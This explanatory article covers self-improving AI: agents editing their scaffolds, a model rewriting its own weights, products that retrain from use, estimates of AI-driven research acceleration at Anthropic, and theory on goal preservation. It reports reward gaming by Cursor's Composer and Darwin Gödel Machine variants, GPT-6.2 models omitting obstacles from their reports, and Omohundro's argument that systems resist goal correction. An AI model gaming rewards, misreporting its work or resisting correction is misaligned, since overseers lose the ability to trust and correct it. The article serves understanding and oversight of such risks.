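# Self-optimising AI: whether to build and sell it, and how to keep it aligned as it changes

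## What is a self-optimising AI system?

A self-optimising AI system is one that changes its own memory, instructions, tools, code or weights to perform better. Examples range from an office assistant that keeps notes on past jobs and rereads them before the next one to an AI laboratory in which today's model writes much of the code that trains its successor. When an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one in turn, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. They call it "full" recursive self-improvement when the loop runs without human involvement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some laboratories use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into the improvement of a model, while others reserve it for the fully autonomous case.

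The idea of AI that improves itself dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

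### The parts, and which of them can change

Most current systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. The model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Training sets the weights, and the builder then normally freezes them, so using the model does not change them.

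A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that runs the commands the model writes, gives it tools for editing files or searching the web, and supplies its instructions. A model whose scaffold lets it work through many steps towards a goal is an agent. Memory is text that the scaffold saves from one session and gives to the model in a later one. Changes to the scaffold or memory can therefore make an agent behave quite differently, even if the model's weights stay the same.

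Text is the easiest part to change. An agent, or a separate process that reads the agent's past sessions, writes new notes or instructions for the next session to start from. Changing the scaffold takes more skill, because the agent has to write working code, such as a better tool for editing files. Changing the weights usually means further training on data from the system's own use.

A system can also help to train the model that will replace it, by writing code, generating training data or running experiments. This is a looser sense of "self". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in the Los Angeles Times report that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Models now do a larger share of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development,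 under human supervision.

| What changes | Who proposes the change | Who approves it | Can people inspect it? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | The agent, or a process that reads its past sessions | The customer, or nobody if updates are automatic | Yes, it is plain text | Yes, if the old text is still there |
| Tools and scaffold code | The agent | An automatic test, a programmer, or both | Yes, as program code | Yes, from an archive of versions |
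| Weights | A training run on data from use; in one recent experiment, the model itself | A set of automatic tests, then the builder | The numbers, yes; what they do, only in part | Yes, if the builder kept the old weights |
| Training of a successor | Staff and models together | The laboratory's staff | Code and data, yes; the new weights, only in part | Before release, by discarding the new model |

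An update check is a requirement that a change must meet before it goes into use. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version, but it doesn't undo the effects of the bad version, such as deleting a customer's files.

### One loop, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example of a system that edits its own scaffold, an agent that writes software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical AI system, so Zhang and colleagues used a test instead. The model inside the agent stayed frozen, and only the Python code around it changed. The agent started with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

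Each round of the loop goes as follows.

1. An archive holds every working version found so far. In the first round it contains only the original agent.
2. The program draws one version from the archive as a parent. A high test score raises a version's odds, a large number of existing offspring lowers them, and no version's odds fall to zero.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its code.
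4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent.

The rule in the last step is deliberately lax. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, and a stricter rule would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, results got worse because one poor edit made every later improvement harder.

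They also ran a comparison in which the original agent did all the editing, however good its offspring became. Scores rose early and then flattened. This comparison is more relevant to concerns about feedback loops, because it suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving agents as well as at the test.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The loop produced sensible engineering changes: viewing a file by line numbers, replacing one passage instead of the whole file, and having a model pick the best of several attempts. Most of these changes carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the original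 scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

People monitored the run, but the loop's own update check was a coding test. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. The archive recorded every change, so that anyone could trace it or roll it back, and the agents could not edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. The update check's weakness is that it measures only coding. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. In a side experiment, some versions gamed the measure they were supposed to improve on.

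Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports better scores on the same two benchmarks with less computing time. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, so there is no separate testing phase between an edit and its use. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to make edits. A builder who relies on a fixed editing procedure as a safeguard would have to store it where the system cannot change it.

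### A model that edited its own weights

Weights normally change through training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts. Even in SEAL, an earlier system in which a model writes its own training data and settings, ordinary training still changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) replaced training by giving a model access to its own weights and having it write new values directly, as program code.

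The model was the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, which anyone can download. In each session it received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace in which the researchers had disabled every training function. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to read its own internal states or to compare the edited and unedited versions of itself on the same problems. In the main series of sessions, the researchers' software then tested the edit once on 256 problems that were not otherwise available in the session. The model saw the result and chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

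Fan and colleagues report eight such sessions. In three, no edit passed the model's own tests, and in two more the model withdrew its edit after the final check showed almost no gain. It submitted an edit in each of the other three. On 490 held-out maths problems with eight answers each, the original model got 57.2% right, and the three edited versions got 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first gain is within the noise, but the other two are clearly real by the researchers' test. In an earlier set-up without the outside check, the model submitted an edit that reached 58.3%.

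The best edit just adds 0.5 to one setting, the "time-step bias", in all 48 layers of a certain type. The original model often reached an answer but didn't stop, in one case repeating a sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit. With the edit, the share of answers cut off at the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Accuracy rose by about the same amount, so most of the improvement probably comes from finishing answers rather than from better mathematics.

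Fan and colleagues also write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the improvements did not compound. Every session started again from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Three edits that all beat the original would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

The final check was a poor guide to the size of the gain, too. It showed the same improvement, 2.5 points, for the edit that went on to gain about half a point on held-out problems and for the one that gained 6.6. (The check allowed much shorter answers than the held-out evaluation, which may explain part of this.)

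Smaller models of the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to itself, solved nothing in its own tests afterwards, and withdrew its edits only at the end of the session. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested that edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy.

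In a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. The repaired copy scored 33.0% on maths problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. It also scored 70.2% on six sets of image problems, compared with 84.3% for the original, although the model had worked out the repair using only text. Because an undamaged model made the repair, Fan and colleagues overstate the result when they liken it to "a broken robot that fixes itself".

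All of these results come from one team working with one model family, mostly on mathematics. The preprint appeared on 16 November 2026 without peer review, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication ten days later. But the sessions behind the largest gains each took only a few hours on a single graphics processor, so other groups can check the claim or copy the method with little computing power.

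Fan and colleagues want someone to evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as for the task, and want each version "confirmed by a person before it is used". In their own experiment, however, the model made the final decision on each edit, and the tests covered accuracy and whether answers finished, but not whether the edited model still refused what the original refused. They argue that people can read such an edit and undo it "like a commit", a logged change to a program. Undoing it is easy, but reading it helps less than the comparison implies, because a reviewer who knows that a bias rose by 0.5 in 48 layers still doesn't know what else has changed in the model's behaviour.

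### Products that learn from use

Customers can already use systems that change after delivery. Cursor, which sells a programming editor with its own coding model, Composer, has described the most frequent weight updates of any maker. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the weights. It then runs the new version through test suites and releases it if it shows no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, whereas most other makers release a new model only every few months, according to a Cursor post about an earlier model.

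The measured benefits are modest. In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues also report two problems. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until staff noticed and changed the reward. A later version, Composer 2.5, is available through subscriptions from $20 a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

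Anthropic's version of learning from use does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful routines, then reorganises the agent's memory. The customer decides whether the new memory takes effect automatically or waits for review. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 past sessions and builds a new memory without altering the old one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that memories are files developers can export and manage. Dreaming is therefore close to the best case in the table for inspection and rollback, at least for customers who turn review on. Anthropic reports that Harvey, which builds legal software, saw completion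 rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, but does not describe the tests. Dreaming launched in May 2026 as a research preview, and developers had to request access.

Hermes Agent goes a step further and changes its own working methods. Nous Research, the company that makes it, advertises in *Hermes Agent* that it "creates skills from experience" and improves them during use. It is free and open source, and it runs on the user's own server, as Udemy's *Hermes Agent 101* describes. This gives users more control over their data, but it also means that no vendor checks a change before it takes effect, which leaves the checking to whoever installed the agent.

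### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the match between what a system does and what the people it should serve want and would endorse. Endorsement matters because people sometimes want things in the moment that they would reject on reflection, and a system trained on momentary reactions will learn to provide those things. Composer's clarifying questions were a small failure of alignment, because the reward did not fall even though users got less of the editing they wanted.

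Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer correct, restrict or stop it. A misaligned system can still be under control. When Cursor's Composer was briefly misaligned, staff who were watching the rate of edits saw it fall and fixed the reward. A well-aligned system could in principle be beyond anyone's control, and its users would then be relying on luck for every later version to stay aligned.

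Alignment tests apply only to the version tested, and a product with a new release every five hours can be more than thirty versions further on within a week. Systems in a laboratory change less often but much more deeply, because a new version may have abilities that the previous one lacked, including some that existing tests don't cover. Thickstun thinks that past attempts to have models improve models brought minor gains and no great creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, counters in the same Los Angeles Times report that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and that the work speeds up as AI takes over more of it. OpenAI, which is pursuing an automated AI researcher, conceded in September 2026 that it had not yet worked out how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and keep the systems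 aligned.

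## How much of its own improvement does AI do today?

At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments for its next model, while people choose the problems and judge the results. Anthropic's models cannot yet build their successors without people. The best outside estimate is that the company improves its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the extra speed. This estimate, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, is quite uncertain.

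### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the largest set of internal figures. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

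From the eightfold increase in code, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one from before 2025. That is a big assumption, because more verbose code raises the line count without raising output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

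Anthropic has also tested Claude on research tasks. In one, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. They do show that Claude can far outperform a skilled person when someone else has set the goal and decided how to measure success.

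In another experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom and asked them whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

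Research judgement is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had set off on a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But the human had chosen badly in all of these cases, which made their choices easier to beat. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

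The two results allow a rough calculation of what would happen if a team always took the model's advice. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the team's decisions are detours, and that the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview. The model then has the better suggestion in 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of cases, which is more than half only when *q* is above 68%. This calculation is crude because it treats every decision as equally important, but it suggests that a team with a lower share of detours would do better to follow its own judgement than to always take the model's advice.

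Anthropic's September figure of 26% needs reading with this in mind, since people supervised the work that Claude led.

Tom's Hardware noted that the June figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after it filed to go public. Claude was also the judge in the test of research judgement.

### What staff think

Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than any other figures in the evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

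If AI literally made Anthropic's technical staff four times as productive, the company would be equally willing to keep its AI or trade it for staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, makes this comparison in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and considers a gain that large very unlikely.

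METR has reasons to be cautious about surveys. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median answers were that the tools had multiplied its value by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which developers had overestimated such gains. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

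By October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model were claiming in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's official estimate in its August risk report had been far lower. According to Benzinga (2026), the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

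### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much better access to Anthropic than any earlier outside estimate. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, use of AI and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

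The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

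Part of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models. METR saw results for three of these, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that with the internal models included, the results no longer fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, which was a possible reading of the public models alone.

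METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But the old rate already included some help from AI, because staff were using Claude for some of their work before October 2025.

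CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. Researchers mainly used the models as assistants, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). So the outside reviewers, who had been sceptical of the company's staff surveys, reached a higher estimate of the acceleration than the company had published.

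Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would show other developers how to speed up. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

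The multiples in circulation differ so widely mostly because they measure different things.

| Multiple | What it measures | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it, April 2026 | The original program | Anthropic |
| 12 | Staff members' estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | The same people without AI | METR, from Slack polls and interviews |
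| 8 | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Anthropic |
| 4 | Research staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | The same people without AI | Anthropic |
| 1.9 | Growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | The rate before October 2025 | METR |

### Could the speed-up be an illusion?

Before METR's study, sceptics had other explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the model might be larger and have used more compute than Anthropic's trend would predict, in which case the pace could fall back later. It also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index, which would inflate their scores relative to independent tests.

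METR's study largely answers the first objection, because METR had the compute data and found no acceleration in compute. The second objection is still unresolved. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index and that the two companies' best public models are now about level. A company that closes a gap improves faster than before, even if nobody's research has sped up. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models would fit this explanation, but METR offers two others. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which is the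 opposite of what sceptics suspect.

A speed-up of some size therefore looks well supported, and a factor of two much less so. All of it concerns one company.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's clearest evidence concerns what a model can do and doesn't show how fast the company is moving. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, tracks self-improvement alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, put GPT-6.2 Astra above that threshold, the first such model OpenAI has released to the public. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it.

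Mowshowitz quotes the card's descriptions of five tests. In the first, the model must use the code and logs of a failed OpenAI research experiment to find out why it failed. In the second, it must write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version does. In the other three, which come at a second stage, the model must cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy, improve an already trained model within fixed limits on time and computing, and build prediction models from machine-learning competition data.

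Each test sets the problem in advance, so the model never has to decide which experiment is worth running. The tests closely resemble Anthropic's 52-fold speed test, and they leave out the part of research where Claude still looked weak. A "High" rating therefore means that the model could contribute a good deal to AI research, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model internally.

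According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before OpenAI widened internal use of Astra, it assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI also found that both new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from reports on their work. This gives people more to check when they use the models for research, and their time for checking is already scarce.

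### When a loop speeds up and when it stalls

Anthropic ran into this shortage as Claude's output grew, because human code review became a bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much a bottleneck of this kind matters. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as before, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the job could go at most five times as fast unless AI took over more of the work. The limit rises to ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, so most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks.

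Here *p* is a share of working time, not Claude's 80% share of merged code. If writing code had taken up 30% of a researcher's time (an invented figure) and became eight times as fast, the researcher would be only about 1.4 times as fast overall. This is one way the amount of code can rise eightfold while research speeds up much less.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but when labour is cheap, people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done it by hand. Such work is valuable, but it may do little to speed up the development of the next model.

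Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up, but a loop keeps accelerating only if each new model shortens the time to the next. Suppose each generation multiplies the speed of research by *a*, while the research needed for the next generation grows by a factor of *b* because the easy discoveries come first. If the first generation takes *T* months, the *n*th takes *T*(*b*/*a*)^(*n* − 1) months.

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. If each successor needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, the generations take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, so progress speeds up. If each needs 1.8 times as much, they take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months. Progress slows down in this case, even though AI speeds up research by the same amount.

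In the accelerating case, the times never add up to more than 60 months, however many generations there are, so the formula predicts endless progress within five years. Physical or human limits would prevent that. For example, if every generation needs at least two months for a training run and its tests, there can't be more than six a year. And once human work takes up most of the cycle, a better model barely shortens the next cycle, and *a* falls towards 1.

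There is some public evidence about *a* at one company and very little about *b*. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but that its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study and it has no confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would matter most here.

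Anthropic expects further acceleration because, it argues, great new ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. But people still choose the problems, and that may be the work that matters most. Anthropic grants that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement, but it thinks that automating the rest is enough for compounding gains. In the terms above, that is true only if *a* stays ahead of *b* while people still set the direction, and the published data are not enough to tell whether it does.

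### Forecasts

The fastest forecasts extend the recent trend. Mowshowitz writes that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid self-improvement published in 2025, and that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which should make anyone wary of confident forecasts in either direction. OpenAI has a later target and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

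A more measurable forecast is the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic puts this at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, doubling about every four months. Three more doublings would bring it to 96 hours, or over two working weeks, in early 2027. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach 96 hours in late 2027. METR may have trouble telling which pace is correct, because Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

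Anthropic also describes a slower future, in which capability curves flatten because chips or electricity run short, or because research judgement does not improve with more computing and data. In the last case, progress would have to wait for a new idea as important as the Transformer, the network design behind all current leading models, and such ideas come years apart. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely because every capability it can measure was still rising along the same curve in June 2026.

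## Why might a system's values change when it changes itself?

Faster improvement would be less worrying if every new version kept the values of the last. But a system that can influence its own updates might choose one that changes its values, and a process that keeps some updates and discards others can change them without anyone choosing the change. According to an influential argument, systems that can influence their updates would try hard to preserve their goals.

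### Goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would protect its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes. Suppose a system wants as many paper clips as possible and can install an update that would make it want staples instead. It judges the update by its present goal and rejects it, because a version that wanted staples would make fewer paper clips. The same reasoning works for nearly any goal. Omohundro calls this self-protection a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

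Omohundro's argument applies equally well to bad goals, so it doesn't reassure people who worry about AI. If the builder made a mistake in the goal, the system would protect the mistake, even from the builder. Builders want a system that leaves its own goals alone but lets the right people correct them, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the system would allow correction. Perfect preservation could also become a fault over time, since people's values change.

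Omohundro allows for exceptions. For example, a system that expects blackmail might serve its old goal better by giving itself an overwhelming aversion to giving in and making sure that everyone knows, because there is no point in threatening a system that will never yield.

It's unclear how much of this applies to current models. A language model's goals are much harder to define than a count of paper clips, and in most of today's self-improvement loops the model doesn't choose which changes to keep. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the agents proposed edits, but a fixed program chose which versions to build on. A system might also try to keep its goals but be unable to tell whether an edit would preserve them.

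### Changing only on proof

A system could avoid such mistakes by refusing any change that it can't prove to be good. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out what this would involve. His machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms, which are statements that it may take for granted. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting program, the rewards and costs, and whatever the builder knows about the environment. In the standard version, the goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life at time *T*:

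*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)].

The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone includes searching for a better rewrite, so the machine makes a change only if it has proved that doing so is better than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the goal.

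Omohundro's goal protection is part of the design, because a rewrite that replaced the goal would have to pass the test under the old goal. But this protects the goal as written, which may not be what the builder meant. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11". A machine with that axiom would get provably better at obtaining that input, whatever the builder had meant it to stand for.

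The machine must also ignore every improvement that it can't prove, however good. It will always miss some, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong in practice, since Zhang and colleagues more than doubled their agent's scores with edits that nobody had proved anything about.

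In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. It arises when a system builds a successor that will go on making decisions of its own. Suppose that a parent agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *S*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule and also uses *S*. The child will face situations that the parent can't foresee, so the parent can't check the child's actions one at a time. It needs a general argument:

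1. The child acts only if *S* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *S* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the child does will be safe.

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the child's code, but it can't prove line 2. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if *S* can prove the statement "if *S* proves *P*, then *P*", then *S* can prove *P*. So if *S* could prove line 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which a trustworthy *S* can't do.

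The parent could still approve a child that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But the child's own child would then need a still weaker system, and after enough generations the system would be too weak to prove much.

Researchers call agents that approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the obstacle as the inability to form this kind of trust. Fallenstein and Soares partly got around it in 2014 by showing that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some convenient facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) uses a similar proof to show that one such environment is a causal graph (a map of which events affect which) with a particular structure.

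*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the obstacle also disappears for agents that reason with probabilities, and credits the observation to Stuart Armstrong. The paper studies agents that always take the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, a rule called updateless decision theory. One of its examples shows why an agent without this rule might rewrite itself. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that follows a standard decision theory refuses. Before the toss, though, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite its decision rule before the toss, even though its goal of making money stays the same. An updateless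 agent would pay anyway, so it gains nothing from the rewrite.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In one theorem, the agent settles its whole policy in a single calculation, so it has no later self to trust. In another, they assume that the agent's separate choices already fit together, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They think such theorems are still far from giving builders much practical advice.

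Training adjusts a neural network's weights without first proving anything, and the Qwen3.5 model that edited its own weights relied on test scores. So the Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent a neural network from improving itself, and it doesn't show that the next version will have different values. It does mean that even a system that reasoned perfectly couldn't, in general, give builders the guarantee they would most like. Builders of neural networks have to rely on tests and a partial understanding of the weights, both of which can miss problems.

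### Drift by selection

If a loop keeps changes that raise a score, it doesn't protect any value the score doesn't measure. Such a value can change without anyone wanting it to, even if the system has no goals in Omohundro's sense.

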